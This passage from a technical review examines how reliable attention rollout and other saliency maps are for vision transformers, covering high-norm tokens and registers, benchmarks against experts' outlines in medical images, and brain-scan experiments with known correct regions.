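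High-norm tokens mostly appeared where a patch was very similar to its neighbours, so the model could overwrite it without losing much. To find out what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers that received just one token from an image:

| Accuracy in identifying | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
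| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch. They held less information about their location and more about the whole image than other tokens did. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information.

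If models use patch tokens to store information because they need storage, extra tokens should free the patches from this role. Darcet and colleagues trained DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 with additional tokens called registers. Like the class token, a register doesn't represent an image patch and starts from learned values, but the model discards it at the end. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared in all three models, and one register was enough to remove the visible spots from DINOv2's attention maps. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2 and from 78.2% to 78.1% for OpenCLIP. The stored information apparently moved to the registers. In one comparison, aircraft types could be identified from a register with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% from high-norm patches in a model without registers.

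Registers had a less uniform effect on finding objects. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST, a method that locates objects from a model's internal features, on a standard set of photographs. With registers, its success rate rose from 35% to 55% for DINOv2 but fell from 39% to 37% for OpenCLIP. For OpenCLIP, they applied LOST to the value vectors, which showed no spots even without registers, although the keys and queries did. The step that computes the values seems to filter out whatever makes the high-norm tokens large. A rollout map could therefore overstate what a high-norm token contributes to the class token.

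A heatmap also leaves out the class token's attention to registers, because registers don't correspond to any part of the image. Some of the weight that appeared on the background before registers were added may therefore be missing from the heatmap, even though the class token still collects information from tokens used for storage.

The maps of an existing model can also be cleaned without retraining it. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons whose activity closely matches the positions of the high-norm tokens, and moves their activity to an added token while the model runs. In OpenCLIP, this removed the bright spots that normally appear in the attention maps at layer 6. In DINOv2, the maps of the later layers then showed the main objects. Because the trained weights stay the same, this is more direct evidence than a comparison of separately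 trained models that the neurons' activity causes the spots.

### What the 2026 reassessment changed

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments and added more models. It confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model, but some of the original claims did not hold for other models.

Darcet and colleagues treated bright spots in the attention map and high-norm tokens as the same thing. The two nearly always coincide in the largest DINOv2 model, but in the next smaller one, DINOv2-L, Baxevanakis and colleagues found bright spots where the token's norm was not unusual. These patches attract attention for some other reason, so a bright background patch does not by itself prove that its token has a high norm.

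Model size alone does not determine whether high-norm tokens appear, either. They appeared in small versions of DeiT-III and in the base version of OpenCLIP, whose norms were higher than those of a much larger OpenCLIP model. Darcet and colleagues had already seen spots in base-size models of both families and suspected that the type of pretraining mattered. Medical researchers often use base-size ViTs, so they cannot assume their models are free of the problem.

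To test what the tokens store, Baxevanakis and colleagues classed the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model as high-norm. They then tried to identify the ImageNet class from one token:

| Model | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT-III, medium | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6% | 57.0% |
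| Swin, small | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

In three of the four models without a hierarchy, high-norm tokens clearly held more information about the whole image than ordinary tokens did. The exception was the small DINOv2 model, which has no tokens with unusually high norms. Its top 2% by norm, used as a comparison, held hardly more than the rest. The loss of position information was less consistent across models. In the largest DINOv2 model, accuracy on the position test was 45% for ordinary tokens and 8% for high-norm ones. In the OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models, both groups scored below 10%, which is too low for the test to show much of a loss.

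The storage explanation does not carry over to the two hierarchical models, Swin and PVT-v2-b2. Swin's high-norm tokens clustered on meaningful parts of the image instead of appearing as isolated spots. In PVT-v2-b2, the high-norm tokens were worse than ordinary tokens for classification, but the position test identified their location every time.

Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that registers clean up the attention maps of DINOv2, the only family for which they had trained models with registers. They still regard the cause of the spots as unknown, and the success of registers does not establish it.

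Yang and colleagues also disagree with the original account about the cause, arguing that position codes are more basic than model size. They found position-related patterns in small and base models whose token norms were not extreme, and weak traces of these patterns in DINOv2 even with registers. The two groups may partly be describing different things, since Yang's grids stay in place when the image changes, while high-norm tokens tend to appear wherever the image is plain.

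Position still affects where high-norm tokens appear. In the original DINOv2, Darcet and colleagues found them more often in certain vertical stripes. They traced the stripes to the training code, which shrank the position codes from a 16 by 16 grid to 7 by 7 without smoothing. The stripes disappeared when they added smoothing. High-norm tokens were also more common near the border, probably because photographers tend to center their subject.

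The black border of a brain scan also consists of nearly identical patches, so high-norm tokens could explain part of the weight that Asare found on the border in ViT-L/16. Asare's maps came from Grad-CAM, which adds up the model's features, so tokens with very large values could stand out in those maps too. Measuring the token norms would be the first step in testing this.

### Spotlight tokens in a brain-imaging model

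A few tokens can also receive most of the attention even when they are not on empty background. *Vision transformer autoencoders captures local and non-local features in brain imaging* (Islam, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a ViT autoencoder trained on 4,597 MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The model compresses each scan into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the scan from that list. The researchers used these numbers to look for genetic influences on brain structure.

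The model had 957 tokens, each representing a three-dimensional patch. From the first attention layer on, all the other tokens attended to a subset of fewer than a fifth of them, which Islam and colleagues call spotlight tokens. Even before the first attention layer, most patches have similar embeddings, with an average correlation of 0.81, while the spotlight tokens' embeddings correlate at only about 0.30 with the majority and with each other.

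Spotlight tokens lay around deep folds of the cortex, along the edges of the ventricles, and in the cerebellum and brainstem. Their locations had a correlation above 0.92 between models that differed only in random seed or length of training. Islam and colleagues think the model concentrates on these patches because they are rich in information. In photographs, by contrast, Darcet and colleagues found that the tokens that drew attention came from redundant patches.

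If nearly all first-layer attention goes to the spotlight tokens, about half or more of any rollout map must lie on them, compared with 18% if attention were spread evenly. The autoencoder was not trained to detect disease. If researchers adapted it to diagnose Alzheimer's disease and the pattern persisted, the edges of the ventricles would be bright in healthy and ill people alike. Because Alzheimer's enlarges the ventricles, a reader could easily mistake this brightness for evidence of the disease.

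### Why a token's position can mislead

High-norm tokens are probably a case where the information at a highlighted spot on a heatmap came from elsewhere in the image. In a photograph of an aircraft, the token for a patch of plain sky may gather information about the wings and tail in the middle layers, while other steps cancel its information about the sky. The last layer's attention map is then bright on the sky, even though the class token receives information about the aircraft from that patch.

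Darcet and colleagues' classifiers could often identify the aircraft from a single high-norm token, which is consistent with this account. But this result shows only that the token contains the information. The model probably also uses it, because the class token attends strongly to high-norm tokens, though the filtered value vectors in OpenCLIP make this less certain.

Rollout can in principle return some of the weight to the wings. Suppose high-norm tokens attract attention only in the upper six of twelve layers. Rollout then passes their weight through the six lower layers, and if the tokens barely attend to themselves, only 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, stays on them through all six. Attention in those layers determines where the rest goes, and the result could well be a diffuse map without isolated spots. But if the same tokens also attract attention in the lowest layers, as in the brain-scan autoencoder,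 rollout will keep returning weight to them.

*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) applied rollout to six language models, including BERT and Llama 3.2, and found the weight concentrated on a few unimportant tokens. The maps for different sentences were also hard to tell apart. A ViT would have the same problem if its rollout maps barely changed from one scan to the next, even if the bright patches happened to lie on the tumour.

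## How often the maps miss the object: comparison with experts' outlines

A published heatmap that misses the object may be a rare failure or the usual result. To find out which, researchers compare many maps with outlines or boxes that people have drawn around the object. They mainly use three measures, and a score on any of them is hard to interpret without knowing what score chance would give.

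### Three measures and their chance scores

The pointing game uses only the brightest point of each map. A map counts as a hit if this point lies inside the object's outline or box, and the method's score is the share of images with a hit. A random point has a probability of hitting equal to the fraction of the image that the object covers.

Energy inside the mask is the weight inside the outline divided by the map's total weight, so a uniform map also scores the fraction of the image that the object covers. Researchers call the same calculation relevance mass accuracy when they know that the region carries the signal.

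Intersection over union (IoU) compares the object with the region of the map where pixel values exceed a threshold. It is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The chance score depends on the size of both regions. If an object covers 18% of the image, a map that marks a random 5% of the pixels scores about 0.04, while a map that marks the whole image scores 0.18. The threshold also limits the best possible score, since a map that marks 5% of the image scores only 0.28 even if all of the marked area is on the object.

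When the target region is large, a mask of the whole image can score higher than an attention map. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) compared attention maps for generated pictures with automatic outlines. For scenes, which fill most of a picture, the attention maps had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.198, while the whole-image mask had 0.605. The attention maps did clearly better than the mask for faces, bodies and words.

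A random point can also be too weak a baseline, because objects tend to lie in predictable places. *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (2026) looked at models that must find the relevant slices of a three-dimensional scan. On chest and abdominal CT, a baseline that favoured the middle slices and ignored the images did better than the learned attention of modern transformers.

### Thirteen methods on eight models

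In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a benchmark of 13 saliency methods on seven vision transformers and one convolutional network. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. For the pointing game, they replaced each outline with the smallest box around it. The boxes covered 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61.

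These are some of the results for ViT-B/16, the only model that allowed rollout:

| Method | Pointing game | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.939 |
| LIME | 0.87 | 1.677 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.926 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.186 |
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 2.692 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.090 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 17.176 |

LIME and RISE both hide many different parts of the image and record how the output changes. Rollout scored 0.64, or about 640 hits per 1,000, compared with 610 for a random point. Plain gradients did no better, and Grad-CAM++ did worse than chance.

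Maximum sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, so a low value means a stable map. Rollout's 0.090 was the best value for any method on any of the eight models. But a method that drew the same map for every image would score a perfect 0, even though its maps would contain no information about the images. Rollout can come close to this if the common weights its rows approach differ little between images. The test also uses only small changes that leave the object in place, so it cannot distinguish a map that depends on the object from one that would stay the same if the object disappeared. Nishankar and colleagues recommend rollout only where stability matters more than spatial precision.

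Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT, but when Nishankar and colleagues measured energy inside the exact outlines instead, the same maps scored 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55. The outlines cover 18% of the image, compared with 59% for the boxes, which contain a lot of background. The new measure also counts the whole map, so a broad blob no longer gets a perfect score just because its peak always lands in the box.

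Relative to chance, 0.51 is a better score than 1.00 in the pointing game, because it is almost three times the chance score of 0.18, whereas 1.00 is only 1.6 times the chance score of 0.61. Still, no method they tested this way put more than 60% of its weight on the object, on any model. It is therefore normal for a large share of the weight to fall outside the object, even in photographs of everyday things. They did not compute this measure for rollout.

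*TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) did so for a model that outlines foot ulcers, and found that the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two methods:

| Method | Energy inside the mask | Pointing game | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.871 | 0.959 | 0.011 |
| Attention rollout | 0.102 | 0.866 | 0.053 |

Rollout's brightest point was on the wound in 87% of the images, but only 10% of its weight was there. A nearly flat map with a slight peak on the wound would produce this combination. A paper could present rollout as accurate by reporting only the pointing game, or as a failure by reporting only the energy.

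Results for one model are also a poor guide to results for another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing-game score on each model and found an average correlation of 0.35 between the rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM, the best method on ViT-B/16, scored below chance on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a different form of attention.

### Medical images

Chung and colleagues, whose polyp results appeared at the start, tested four kinds of medical image. For each, they trained ViT-B/16 from four starting points: random weights, pretraining with ImageNet labels, and two kinds of pretraining without labels, called DINO and MAE. Medical experts drew boxes around the diseased region in 50 images of each kind. The table shows the pointing-game score of the last layer's attention map, with the model's accuracy in brackets:

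| Images | Random weights | ImageNet labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon polyps | 0.96 (96.0%) | 0.36 (99.7%) | 0.68 (99.6%) | 0.96 (99.6%) |
| Breast tumours (MRI) | 0.18 (74.6%) | 0.30 (78.9%) | 0.52 (78.5%) | 0.36 (79.8%) |
| Inflamed oesophagus | 0.98 (69.3%) | 0.88 (85.3%) | 0.96 (85.0%) | 0.82 (85.5%) |
| Bone X-rays | 0.40 (70.2%) | 0.94 (80.6%) | 0.90 (81.0%) | 0.76 (82.2%) |

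With 50 images, a score of 0.68 has a margin of error of about 0.13, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The large differences are too big to be chance, and they do not follow the models' accuracy. The least accurate model had the highest score for the oesophagus, and the most accurate model had by far the lowest score for polyps.

The study gives no chance scores, and Chung and colleagues warn that the boxes in the oesophagus and bone images are often large and include healthy tissue, which inflates the results. IoU is a stricter measure. For the models pretrained with DINO, attention maps had an IoU of 0.54 on polyps, 0.43 on the oesophagus, 0.41 on bones and only 0.07 on breast tumours. Chung and colleagues calculated these scores by drawing the tightest box around the brightest 5% of each map. Two bright spots in opposite corners would give a box that covers the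 whole image, so a scattered map can also score well on this version of IoU if the diseased region is large.

Chung and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM and the gradient-based method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf. The gradient-based method of Chefer et al. usually had the best IoU, and Chung and colleagues recommend it for medical images. Grad-CAM was usually the worst, with a hit rate of at most 12% on breast tumours, although it was the best method for ViT-B/16 in the ImageNet benchmark. The two studies applied Grad-CAM at different points in the last layer, which may explain part of the difference.

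Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle (2026) compared rollout maps with radiologists' annotations in *Is our attention misplaced?* They trained ViTs to separate healthy from diseased chest X-rays and mammograms, and reported that rollout agreed with the annotations at 94.7% and 97.0%. A convolutional network, whose maps came from occlusion, reached 88.1% and 94.9%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the attention is not misplaced.

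A high score on this measure is much easier to get than finding the lesion. Zhu and colleagues divided each map into bright and dark pixels and counted the share that matched the annotation, including pixels left dark in both. The radiologist marks nothing in a healthy image, so a blank map, with every pixel dark, matches perfectly. The accuracy figures imply that about two thirds of the chest X-rays in the test were healthy. If the annotations covered 16% of the average diseased X-ray, using blank maps for every X-ray would score 94.7%. About half of the mammograms showed cancer, and blank maps would match rollout's score on them if the annotations covered 6% of the image. The study doesn't report a blank map's score, so its results do not show that rollout found the lesions.

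Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Slice Transformer*, asked a radiologist to judge the maps directly. Their model uses DINOv2 to process each slice of a three-dimensional scan and a second transformer to combine the slices. The map multiplies the attention to each slice by the attention to the patches within it. The radiologist, who did not know which model had produced a map, rated 50 maps from each of three data sets:

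| Scans | Right slice highlighted | Core of the lesion highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Chest CT | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

Of the transformer's 150 maps, 136 highlighted the right slice, but only 57 pointed to the core of the lesion. When Grad-CAM was used to explain a convolutional network, 37 maps highlighted the right slice and none pointed to the core.

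The knee scans gave the most striking result. The model detected torn menisci fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its maps nearly always highlighted the right slice but almost never the tear. The model may have used other signs of injury in the same slice, or it may have attended to tokens elsewhere that held information about the tear. Müller-Franzes and colleagues also tried a version of DINOv2 with registers, but it did not improve the diagnoses, and its maps were less focused.

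### Training attention onto the lesion

If attention misses the lesion, one possible remedy is to train the model to attend to it. Carlini, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) did this in *Enhancing accuracy and explainability in colorectal lesion classification with attention-supervised Vision Transformers*, for models that classify colon polyps by shape. They used colonoscopy videos of 100 polyps, with a box around the polyp in every frame. They first trained each ViT only to reduce the share of the class token's last-layer attention that fell outside the box. They then trained it to classify the polyps in the usual way, with no further control over attention.

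They tested six models on a task with two shape classes and another with three. The table compares ordinary training with training that included the first stage. "Attention" is the share of the map's weight inside the box:

| Model | Attention, two classes | Accuracy, two classes | Attention, three classes | Accuracy, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.10 → 0.34 | 68.8% → 71.9% | 0.10 → 0.32 | 50.7% → 58.1% |
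| ViT-L/16 | 0.09 → 0.75 | 71.4% → 68.8% | 0.08 → 0.73 | 56.9% → 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.08 → 0.23 | 63.2% → 54.7% | 0.09 → 0.14 | 46.9% → 48.7% |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 → 0.41 | 71.2% → 61.4% | 0.06 → 0.18 | 48.3% → 49.9% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.12 → 0.77 | 65.2% → 67.5% | 0.12 → 0.79 | 53.9% → 58.5% |
| DINOv2-L | 0.10 → 0.76 | 60.7% → 62.6% | 0.10 → 0.86 | 51.8% → 54.6% |

Attention moved onto the polyp in every case, but accuracy did not reliably improve. With three classes, four of the six models made statistically significant gains. With two classes, only ViT-B/16 did, and the two models with 32-pixel patches became much worse. Carlini and colleagues suggest that such coarse patches conflict with tightly focused attention. The size of the shift in attention did not predict the gain in accuracy. The most improved model gained 7.4 points with only a third of its attention on the polyp, whereas ViT-L/16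 gained 0.6 points with almost three quarters there. All of these accuracies were measured on frames from just ten test polyps.

The same study shows that a well-placed map can mean little. One comparison method trains a model to give similar Grad-CAM maps for an image and an altered copy. On ViT-B/16, this put 88% of the attention inside the box, the best overlap for that model in the study, but accuracy fell from 68.8% to 66.5% with two classes and from 50.7% to 45.2% with three. The attention share was the same to three decimal places in ten training runs, a pattern Carlini and colleagues describe as degenerate.

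Carlini and colleagues propose using overlap as a sign of confidence, because after their training most models were more accurate on frames where more than half of the attention lay on the polyp. In the three-class task, ViT-L/16 was 34 percentage points more accurate on these frames, but ViT-B/16 was 4 points less accurate. Polyp size could explain some of the link, since a large polyp has a large box that contains more attention by chance, and it may also be easier to classify. The significance tests also treat thousands of frames as independent, although they come from the same ten polyps.

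Even where accuracy improves, the trained map may not show what the model uses. The training controls only the last layer's attention weights. By that layer, the polyp's tokens have exchanged information with the rest of the image many times, so a model could satisfy the training by moving background information into the polyp's tokens, the reverse of what happens with high-norm tokens. The map would look right even if the decision depended on the background. Carlini and colleagues report no evidence of this, but they also did not remove the polyp or the background to see which one the classification depended on.

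Other recent methods leave similar gaps. *Learning To Focus* (2026) steers attention during training towards anatomical regions that a separate segmentation model outlines. *Hierarchy-Aware and Anatomy-Guided Learning for Lung Ultrasound Video Classification* (2026) steers only three or six attention heads in one layer, using outlines of the lung lining. A map of those heads would look anatomically sensible even if the other heads supplied most of the evidence.

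In the Alzheimer's model of V, Padhye and colleagues (2025), in *Rel-SA*, the preference for certain regions is part of the attention formula:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + Φ)

Here d is the length of the queries and keys, and Φ is a table of bonuses for pairs of patches. The bonuses come from two brain atlases and are larger for regions that the disease is known to affect, such as the hippocampus. This adds only 24 parameters. V and colleagues report that accuracy in telling patients from healthy people rose from 79.9% to 83.2% on the ADNI collection of brain scans and from 82.8% to 87.4% on another, AIBL.

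The gain suggests that the anatomical hint helps the model. The rollout maps are much weaker evidence, because rollout multiplies the attention matrices, which now contain the bonus, so it will tend to favour the chosen regions in patients and healthy people alike. The maps therefore agree with the neuroscience literature partly because of which regions the researchers chose. The researchers also tested the regions more directly by giving the model only one group at a time. The group with the hippocampus gave an AUC of about 0.66, and a group that included the cerebellum and motor areas gave 0.44, compared with 0.86 for the whole brain. The hippocampus group therefore carries some usable signal, though far less than the whole brain.

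Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether better-placed maps go with better models. They trained convolutional networks with several methods that use experts' outlines. Some methods penalise saliency outside the outline, and others train the network to produce the same internal features when the pixels outside the outline are shuffled.

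Their first task was to tell images with one cross from images with two. In the training images, a small box also indicated the answer by which bottom corner it was in, and in the test images the corners were swapped. An ordinary network relied on the box and got an AUC of 0. Networks trained with the outlines did much better, and their maps highlighted the crosses instead of the box. But a network trained only on images with a shuffled background also handled the test images, even though its maps still highlighted the box.

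Viviano and colleagues then built two tasks from real medical images in which disease was correlated with the imaging site or the viewing angle, and changed this correlation between training and test. The training methods again improved performance on the test images, but how well a network's maps matched the outlines was not strongly related to how well it performed. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be tied to a particular location in the image. For example, if a model recognises a hospital by the overall contrast of its scans, that cue is also present inside the lesion, so moving the map onto the lesion would not remove it.

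### What overlap can establish

Overlap with an expert's outline measures plausibility better than a few selected pictures do. It can show that a method's maps are no better located than a random point, or that two models with the same accuracy have very different maps. When a map falls outside the object, overlap alone cannot show whether the cause is a shortcut, real context, information that has moved between tokens or a misleading method.

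The polyp model's 36% hit rate is compatible with all four. The MAE-pretrained model's 96% hit rate is also ambiguous, because its attention could fall on the polyp while its decision depends on brightness or sharpness that the polyp shares with the rest of the picture.

Chung and colleagues choose a saliency method by how well its maps overlap with experts' outlines of the lesion, which assumes that the models use the lesion. They caution that models may rely on spurious correlations, in which case such comparisons can favour the wrong method. If a model relies on a shortcut outside the lesion, the most faithful method will have one of the lowest overlap scores. A good lesion detector would score highest, even if it had no connection to the classifier.

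## Brain-scan experiments in which the right answer is known

Suppose a model estimates the volume of the hippocampus from a brain scan, and its saliency map is brightest on the ventricles. The map would score poorly against an expert's outline of the hippocampus. But older brains tend to have a smaller hippocampus and larger ventricles, so the model could estimate hippocampal volume from the ventricles. The ventricles also stand out clearly from the surrounding tissue, which may make them easier for a network to learn than the small, folded hippocampus. The map is correct if the model uses the ventricles as a proxy, but wrong if it measures the hippocampus itself.

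Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, removed this ambiguity by constructing labels that a model can predict only from one particular region of the brain. If a map then highlights a different region, the reason cannot be that the model relied on a proxy.

In one of their experiments, different saliency methods gave opposite results. They trained a network to estimate people's age from MRI scans, then compared its maps for 142 people with multiple sclerosis and for matched healthy people. The disease enlarges the ventricles, as ageing does. Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM indicated that the area around the ventricles added more to the predicted age of the patients than to that of the healthy people. SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the scan 20 times and averages the resulting gradients, indicated that it added less. The first result suggests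 that the model mistakes the effects of the disease for ageing, and the second that it has learned to discount them. The maps came from the same model and scans, and their appearance gives no reason to prefer either result.

### Labels that depend on one region

UK Biobank provides measurements of many brain regions, such as their volume, thickness or brightness, and Siegel and colleagues chose ten of these measurements. The raw measurements are unsuitable as labels because head size, ageing and differences between scanners make them correlate with anatomy all over the brain.

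To correct the volume of the left hippocampus, for example, the researchers started with 99 measurements of structures below the cortex and left out everything that concerned the hippocampus on either side. They reduced the rest to principal components, which are combinations of measurements that capture the variation they share. Then they predicted the hippocampal volume from these components and kept only the error of the prediction:

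corrected volume = measured volume − volume predicted from other regions

A person with a high corrected value has a larger hippocampus than expected from the rest of their brain. Of the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that correlated significantly with hippocampal volume, 11% lay in the hippocampus or within 2 cm of it before the correction, and 90% did afterwards. The number of components ranged from 15 for the brain stem to 425 for the gyrus rectus, a fold on the underside of the frontal lobe. The researchers chose each number by eye, picking the one whose correlation map best matched the region, and they acknowledge that this is subjective.

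They then checked whether any proxies remained. They set the target region to zero in every scan and trained new networks on the altered scans. The table shows R², the share of the variation between people that a network predicts:

| Corrected measure | Whole scan | Region removed |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of the caudate | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Brightness of the pallidum | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Volume of the hippocampus | 0.72 | 0.04 |
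| Volume of the lateral ventricle | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Thickness of the short insular gyrus | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Volume of the brain stem | 0.77 | 0.31 |

R² fell to 0.04 or less for nine of the ten measures. These networks were trained from scratch on the altered scans, so they could have learned to use a proxy, but they found almost nothing. The exception was the brain stem, which has a large, distinctive shape and many connections to its surroundings.

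It is less clear how far from the region this result applies. The researchers also removed a margin around each region, but they give its width as 20 mm in one passage and 2 mm in another. If it was 20 mm, the check rules out only proxies more than 20 mm from the region.

### Four stages and three measures

The study used scans from 45,760 people, with a tenth of them held back for testing. The main network was a three-dimensional ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional design. The tasks had four stages:

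1. **Single regions.** The network predicts one of the corrected measures. The correct map covers that region in a brain atlas.
2. **Artificial diseases.** A person counts as a patient if one corrected measure is high and another is low. In one of the two diseases, patients have a thick postcentral gyrus and a small hippocampus. The correct map covers both regions.
3. **White-matter lesions.** The network predicts the total volume of small bright spots that doctors associate with stroke and dementia. The correct map covers each person's own lesions, as outlined by software.
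4. **Brain age.** The network predicts a person's age, for which there is no single correct region. The researchers ranked 101 regions by their brightness in the map and compared the top 17 with 17 regions that a meta-analysis had linked to ageing.

The correct answer is less certain in the later stages. The lesion volumes are uncorrected, so a network might still use enlarged ventricles as a proxy for them. The brain-age stage measures only plausibility, and a random ranking would match about 17% of the regions. The artificial diseases have a different weakness, which is that the networks were only slightly more accurate than one that called everyone healthy. They classified 83% and 80% of people correctly, and about 75% of people were healthy.

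Siegel and colleagues scored the maps on three measures. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a map's weight that lies inside the correct region. The true positive rate is the share of maps in which the correct region is among the three brightest. With more than 100 regions, a random ranking would score at most 3%. The false positive rate is the share of maps with a misleading bright spot, defined as one that lies more than 2 cm from the correct region and is brighter than 99% of the points within 2 cm of it.

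Before scoring, the researchers took the absolute values of the weights, smoothed the map and kept only the brightest 1%. They chose this cutoff because it gave the best scores for nearly every method and task. A high relevance mass accuracy therefore means that a map's peaks are in the right place, but its fainter parts could be anywhere.

### How the methods scored

SmoothGrad had a significantly higher relevance mass accuracy across the tasks than any version of Grad-CAM or relevance propagation. The other two measures show how the methods failed. The table gives Grad-CAM's results for the network's last layer, the usual choice, and the range over four common versions of relevance propagation:

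| Corrected measure | Grad-CAM, true positives | SmoothGrad, true positives | Relevance propagation, false positives | SmoothGrad, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 71% | 99% | 11–45% | 1% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
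| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 23–35% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |

Grad-CAM often missed the correct region altogether. Its maps are coarse, so Siegel and colleagues also applied it to earlier layers, which give finer maps. Moving one layer group earlier raised its true positive rate for the hippocampus from 6% to 65% but lowered the rate for the caudate from 84% to 8%. No layer worked for all the regions, so low resolution cannot fully explain the misses.

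Relevance propagation produced sharper maps, but they often highlighted regions unrelated to the label, in many cases on both sides of the brain. For the thickness of the short insular gyrus, at least 86% of the maps had a misleading bright spot. A reader could easily mistake such a symmetrical pattern for a real effect, much as Mbonu and colleagues took symmetrical rollout maps as a sign that their model compares the two halves of the brain.

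The researchers found the same pattern of results when they replaced ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. The scores favour the interpretation based on SmoothGrad's maps, that the age model discounts the enlarged ventricles of multiple sclerosis patients. They do not prove it, because the correct map for the age model is unknown.

### The reversed ranking on photographs

Siegel and colleagues also tested the methods on ImageNet photographs, using a two-dimensional ResNet-50 and treating 7,769 object outlines as the correct answers. Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM now had high relevance mass accuracy, while SmoothGrad did comparatively poorly.

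Their explanation is that the two popular methods were developed on photographs and make assumptions that don't hold for brain scans. Grad-CAM usually relies on the last convolutional layer, where a network trained on photographs combines edges and textures into whole objects. A white-matter lesion is just a group of unusually bright voxels, so the network may detect it in a much earlier layer. The lesion may also be too small to show up in the last layer's coarse grid.

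The usual rules for relevance propagation became popular partly because they trace the outlines of objects cleanly. In a brain scan, the sharpest outlines belong to structures such as the ventricles and the brain stem, whatever the label is. Many of these rules also reduce or discard negative contributions. This may help pick out an object in a photograph, but when a model estimates a volume, evidence for a lower value matters as much as evidence for a higher one. The simplest rule, which amounts to multiplying each voxel's value by its gradient, did well on the brain scans. This suggests that the problem comes from the added rules rather than from relevance propagation itself. The researchers did not test the possible causes separately.

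The two tests behind the reversal also differed in more than the kind of image. The brain labels had been corrected to remove proxies, whereas a network that recognises a boat in a photograph may well use the water around it, so the object's outline is only a guess at the correct map. The researchers discarded negative weights for the photographs but not for the brain scans. Still, the results make it risky to choose a method for brain imaging based on its scores on photographs, such as Grad-CAM's first place for ViT-B/16 in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues.

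The study tested only convolutional networks, which is a larger gap for anyone interpreting a rollout map. It did not test attention rollout or any vision transformer, so SmoothGrad's success may not carry over to either. The University of Tübingen's project *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging* (2026 to 2028) is meant to extend this kind of validation to other architectures.

The design would suit rollout because it provides ten labels for the same scans. Researchers could train one ViT per label, then compare the maps for the hippocampus and gyrus rectus labels to see whether the bright area moves from one region to the other. If it did not move, as might happen in models with the spotlight tokens that Islam and colleagues described, the maps would reveal little about how the models predict either measure.

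### Suppressor variables

A model can have a good reason to use a region that contains no information about the label. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two measurements. The first contains the signal s together with a disturbance d, and the second contains only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d,  x₂ = d

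Suppose that s is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, and that d is +1 for a bright scan and −1 for a dark one. Then x₁ could be the brightness of the diseased tissue and x₂ the brightness of a patch of background. If illness and scan brightness are unrelated, four cases are equally common:

| Label s | Disturbance d | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
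| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A model using only x₂ can do no better than chance, since x₂ is +1 equally often in patients and healthy people. A model using only x₁ is right at most 75% of the time, because the value 0 occurs in both groups. But x₁ − x₂ gives the right answer every time. The background is a suppressor variable, and the best model gives it as much weight as the diseased tissue.

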